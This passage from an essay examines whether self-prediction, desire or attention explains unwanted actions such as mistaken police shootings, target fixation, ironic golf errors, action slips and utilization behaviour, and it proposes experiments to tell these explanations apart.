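The officer who fires too late is only an anecdote, because the post doesn't name a study or an incident. A very similar phrase, "scenario fulfillment", comes from the US Navy's investigation of the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats when its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the investigation blamed sailors who misread the radar data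 under the pressure of combat, although Navy officials had feared that the ship's radar system was at fault.

The ship's recordings showed the plane climbing to nearly 13,000 feet. Several of the crew remembered it below 8,000 feet, and the captain heard just before he fired that it was descending. He had less than four minutes to decide. Medical officers advising the investigators thought that after a crewman reported a signal typical of an F-14, one of the men tracking the plane unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected.

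But the captain was acting on his wishes. He believed a fighter was attacking his ship, and he wanted to protect it. The crew's expectation led to the disaster by giving him a false belief about the plane, which is how the Humean theory would explain it.

The experiment in *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012) is closer to the post's example. Thirty-six police officers watched videos in which suspects suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. In one version of the test, a cannon could fire small plastic bullets at the officers. With the cannon switched on, they shot surrendering suspects more often, aimed less accurately and responded faster to suspects with guns. Their eye movements didn't seem to change, so *Shoot or don't shoot?* concludes that anxious officers rely more on the threat they expect and less on what they see.

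That conclusion favours prediction, but the officers were predicting the suspect's actions, not their own. The desire explanation also fits. If officers thought that shooting first would keep them from being shot, they had a reason to accept more mistaken shots in order to shoot sooner. The eye movements are some evidence against the attention explanation, although people can look straight at a man's raised hands without noticing them.

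Some real shootings may have a simpler cause. In laboratory tasks, people typically need about a fifth of a second to cancel a movement, so an officer can see someone surrender and still be too late to stop. Police1, a website for police officers, describes a German officer who was startled by the flash of a 14-year-old boy's camera and then heard a loud noise. He realised that the noise had been his own gun only when he counted his shells.

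To separate the explanations, researchers could have the cannon fire at random moments, so that shooting no longer protected the officers. If the officers still shot as many surrendering suspects, they couldn't be doing it to avoid a bullet. Researchers could then vary how many suspects were armed to see how much the officers' expectations mattered. To test the attention explanation, they could have officers practise an alternative, such as stepping behind cover, until it came to mind easily.

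### Steering towards what one is watching

The term "target fixation" comes from the training of fighter-bomber pilots in the Second World War, some of whom flew into the targets they were attacking. Pilots also use it more loosely, for narrowed attention that doesn't end in a collision. In *Target fixation*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, an F-15 pilot says he was so focused on his targets that he didn't know he had lost three feet of his right wing until another pilot told him.

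Experimental evidence suggests that people steer towards what they look at. In *Gaze-eccentricity effects on automobile driving performance*, Readinger, Chatziastros and colleagues (2001) had people drive down the middle of a straight simulated road at 72 km/h. A rotating ring with a gap in it appeared straight ahead or 15, 30 or 45 degrees to either side. Drivers had to press a button when the gap reached a certain position, so the researchers could discard trials in which a driver hadn't been looking at the ring.

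Drivers drifted towards the side they were looking at, and in a further test they did so even when looking only 5 degrees from straight ahead. The journal article on this research, *Gaze-eccentricity effects on road position and steering* (2002), reports that the drift grew with the angle up to about 15 degrees and didn't depend on speed.

The drift does not seem to come from the head pulling the arms round as it turns, because it remained when the researchers strapped drivers' heads in place. It also remained when they reversed the steering, so that drivers had to turn the wheel *away* from the ring to move towards it. Readinger and colleagues concluded that the drivers were trying to bring about something they perceived. Looking to the side may distort people's sense of which way they are heading, so that they correct an error that isn't there.

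If so, a driver can steer towards something without expecting or wanting to hit it. The ring wasn't frightening, and the drivers were trying to stay in the middle of the road. Desire may still explain why a frightened driver stares at a tree, since a driver can feel an urgent need to watch a threat without wanting to hit it. However, the simulator experiment doesn't show that looking at a tree is enough to make someone crash into it. The evidence for that is still mostly stories from pilots and motorcyclists.

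A better test would separate where drivers look from what they predict will happen. Researchers could ask one group of drivers to watch a barrier that they were confident of missing. They could convince a second group that they would probably hit the barrier, then ask them to watch the gap beside it. Gaze would be the more important cause if the first group hit the barrier more often, and prediction would be if the second group did.

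### How the idea of a movement could produce it

A much older theory directly links the thought of an outcome to the movement that brings it about. The physiologist William Carpenter introduced the term "ideo-motor" in 1852, and William James gave the theory's best-known version in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James thought that the idea of a movement's effects, including how the movement will feel, tends to produce the movement unless a competing idea prevents it.

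James's example is getting out of bed on a freezing morning. A man lies there for an hour telling himself to get up, and each time the thought of the cold stops him. Then his mind wanders to the day ahead, and he finds he has got up. According to James, the man got up because the idea of doing so finally occurred to him when he wasn't thinking about the cold.

On this theory, the prediction and attention explanations of the officer's shot are parts of one explanation. The thought of shooting normally comes with opposing thoughts, such as the thought of an unarmed man dying. If fear drives those out, the thought of shooting could be enough to make him shoot. Opposing thoughts might also explain why people who expect to drink too much can usually take precautions instead, since they have time to think about the hangover.

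Modern ideomotor theory explains how the brain could turn the idea of an effect into a muscle command, a problem that Byrnes thinks has no straightforward solution. Whenever people move, they learn what effect follows, and the brain can then use that link in reverse. In 2001 Birgit Elsner and Bernhard Hommel tested this by having people press two keys, one producing a high tone and the other a low tone. Later the tones signalled which key to press. People responded faster when a tone signalled the key that had produced it than when it signalled the other key. When they were free to choose, they tended to press the key that had produced the tone they heard.

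Wilfried Kunde reported a related effect the same year. People were quicker to press a key softly if a quiet tone would follow than if a loud one would. The tone came only after they had pressed, so they must have anticipated it while preparing the movement.

These experiments are good evidence that people use expected effects to select movements. But the participants had already agreed to press keys, so the tones affected only which key they pressed and how quickly, not whether they pressed one. In Sotala's examples, an idea would have to be strong enough to make a person do something they want to avoid.

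### Trying not to overshoot

Daniel Wegner's research on ironic errors comes closer, because the participants were trying to avoid a particular mistake. Wegner and colleagues reported in 1998 that when novice golfers were told not to overshoot, they hit the ball further if they also had to remember a number. In another experiment, people held a pendulum and tried to stop it swinging in a certain direction. It moved more in that direction when they were counting backwards or holding a brick in the other hand.

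Wegner thought that avoiding something takes two mental processes. One takes effort and looks for thoughts that fit the goal, such as a golf ball stopping at the hole. The other runs without effort and checks for signs of failure, so it has to keep some record of what counts as failure. When people are tired, anxious or busy, the search falters but the checking continues, which brings to mind the thing they are trying to avoid.

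*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies comparing people who tried to suppress a thought with people who tried to concentrate on it. The suppressors had the thought much less when they had nothing else to do (d = −1.38), but somewhat more under mental load (d = 0.34). That fits Wegner's theory, but load also makes it harder to concentrate, so part of the difference under load could come from the concentrating group losing the thought. The studies also measured thoughts rather than actions, and a golfer can think about overshooting without doing it.

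For movements, the best summary is *A systematic review of ironic effects of motor task performance under pressure* (2023), which found that 22 of 24 studies supported Wegner's theory. I would give that count less weight than it seems to deserve. The studies were too different for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, and most were small. Recep Gorgulu, one of the reviewers, was the lead author of nine of the studies. One of the 22 found the effect when people had plenty of time but not when they were under pressure, which is the opposite of what Wegner's theory implies.

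One of the other two studies found that golfers told not to leave the ball *short* hit it further under mental load. The paper interpreted this as overcompensation. Together with Wegner's result, it suggests that distracted golfers may simply hit the ball harder, whatever they are told.

Later experiments deal with this by counting different kinds of miss separately. Gorgulu (2019), in *An Examination of Ironic Effects in Air-Pistol Shooting under Pressure*, told 57 experienced shooters to avoid one part of the target. When they were anxious, they hit that part more often, but their other misses didn't increase. If anxiety had only made them clumsier, every kind of miss should have become more common.

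Desire explains little here. A shooter has no reason to want to hit the forbidden zone, and in 14 of the 24 studies the researchers used money to raise the pressure. Attention is a better explanation. In a simulated penalty shoot-out, some footballers who had been told not to shoot at the goalkeeper looked at him for longer and kicked the ball closer to him. Telling players to shoot past the goalkeeper affected their kicks in much the same way, so mentioning him may matter more than forbidding a shot at him.

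The experiments in *Anxiety and Ironic Errors of Performance* are more favourable to ideomotor theory. People watched coloured balls roll down a chute and had to respond to some colours but not others. When they were anxious, those told not to *stop* balls of one colour stopped more of them, but those told not to *let* a colour *go* did about as well as when they were calm. The thought of stopping a ball could set off the movement needed to stop it, whereas letting a ball go takes no movement. The 2023 review instead uses Wegner's explanation, that an instruction not to let a colour go takes less effort to follow.

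Even if thinking about a mistake causes it, the thought need not be a prediction, because a golfer can think about overshooting without believing that he will. To test whether prediction matters, researchers could ask golfers before each putt how likely they are to overshoot. If the instruction causes the error but the golfers' estimates make no further difference, then thinking about overshooting is enough to cause it. If prediction is the cause, golfers who give higher estimates should overshoot more often than equally skilled and equally nervous golfers who had the same instruction but give lower ones.

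### Driving to work on a Saturday

Psychologists call it an action slip when someone sets off for the garden centre on a Saturday morning and ends up at work by mistake. In the late 1970s James Reason asked 35 people to keep diaries of such mistakes for two weeks, and they recorded more than 400. William James had earlier described absent-minded people who go upstairs to change for dinner and end up in bed, because they usually go to bed after undressing.

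The driver wasn't frightened and didn't want to go to work, so the desire explanation doesn't fit. Her distraction explains why she didn't stop herself, but not why she drove to work instead of somewhere random. Explaining that requires a habit linking the junction to her usual turning. If habits are predictions of one's own actions, as some neuroscientists think, then a prediction helped produce an act she didn't want.

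But if a passenger had asked her where she was going, she would have said the garden centre. Her conscious self-prediction matched what she wanted but not what she did. So an action slip can be evidence that people have predictions linking situations to movements, and that these can override what a person expects of herself.

A sign for the garden centre at the junction would help to show how strong the habit is. If the sign keeps her on course, the habit takes over only when she forgets her intention. If she still turns towards work while reading the sign aloud, the habit can override an intention she is actively thinking about. To rule out a hidden wish to get some work done, researchers could test whether she also turns towards an office where she no longer works.

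### Using whatever is within reach

Damage to the frontal lobes can cause repeated actions that resemble slips. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who picked up and used objects he put in front of them, though he hadn't asked them to. One put on a pair of glasses, then a second pair over the first, and then a third. Lhermitte called this utilization behaviour and thought that the frontal lobes normally suppress such responses.

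When he asked patients why they had used the objects, some answered that they thought he wanted them to. This is a reasonable guess if a doctor silently holds out a jug and a glass, and it would mean they acted from an ordinary desire and a mistaken belief. Tim Shallice and colleagues therefore watched a patient while he was busy with other tests. The patient used nearby objects even though nobody had drawn his attention to them, so politeness probably isn't the whole explanation.

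These patients usually don't seem to mind what they are doing, but people with a rarer condition called anarchic hand do. Sergio Della Sala and colleagues described a woman who watched in dismay as her left hand took leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. Her case is probably the clearest positive result on the conflict test. She didn't want to eat the bones, and she was horrified, so she had almost certainly considered the alternative. But her dismay suggests that she hadn't expected to do it, at least consciously. Seeing the bones seems to have set off a familiar movement that she couldn't stop.

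If the frontal lobes normally suppress such movements, healthy people may always have the same tendencies, and extreme stress might also briefly weaken that suppression. This is speculative, because the damage could also have changed how strongly objects prompt actions.

Testing a patient with utilization behaviour on objects he wouldn't normally use would help show whether his self-model contributes to the behaviour. A lifelong non-smoker who sees a cigarette and a lighter should leave them alone if he acts on a prediction of what someone like him would do. If the sight of an object is enough to prompt its use, he should light the cigarette.

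### Movements, events and people like oneself

Sotala's claim is about what people expect of someone like themselves, but the expectations in these cases are about other things. The golfer has an idea of where the ball will go, a driver's habit links a junction to a turn of the wheel, and the crew of the Vincennes expected an attack. None of these people needed an opinion about their own character, so the cases give no direct evidence that such an opinion can produce an unwanted act.

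These examples do support part of what Sotala said. It would be misleading to say that the woman in the car park wanted to go to work, or that the shooters wanted to hit the forbidden zone. Byrnes could accept this and reply that these are failures of control that last a few seconds and that people correct as soon as they notice. But the woman with the tax forms notices all day that she isn't doing them. Whatever keeps her on the sofa must persist even while she thinks about doing the forms, so neither a slip nor a moment of panic is a good model for her behaviour.

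The post that Sotala quoted extends the idea to longer periods. It suggests that stress can stop people from seeing alternatives even when their lives aren't in danger, and that some stay for a lifetime with a partner they are unexcited about because they can't see any other option. It offers no study of this either. Someone who believes she has no alternative may be acting on that belief and an ordinary desire not to be alone. If she leaves soon after a friend points out that she could afford a flat, her belief about her options was probably what kept her there. If she agrees about the flat but stays because she "isn't the kind of person who leaves", that looks more like a self-prediction, although it could also be loyalty or fear.

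The police experiment could test self-prediction more directly. Before the officers faced the cannon, researchers could show each one a false record of their earlier performance, chosen at random. Half would read that they tended to fire too soon, and half that they tended to hold their fire. Everyone would then see the same suspects and lose money for each mistaken shot. If the officers in the "too soon" group shot more of the suspects who surrendered, their self-image would have led them towards an outcome they were trying to avoid. But they might become more careful, like the woman who leaves her bank cards at home.
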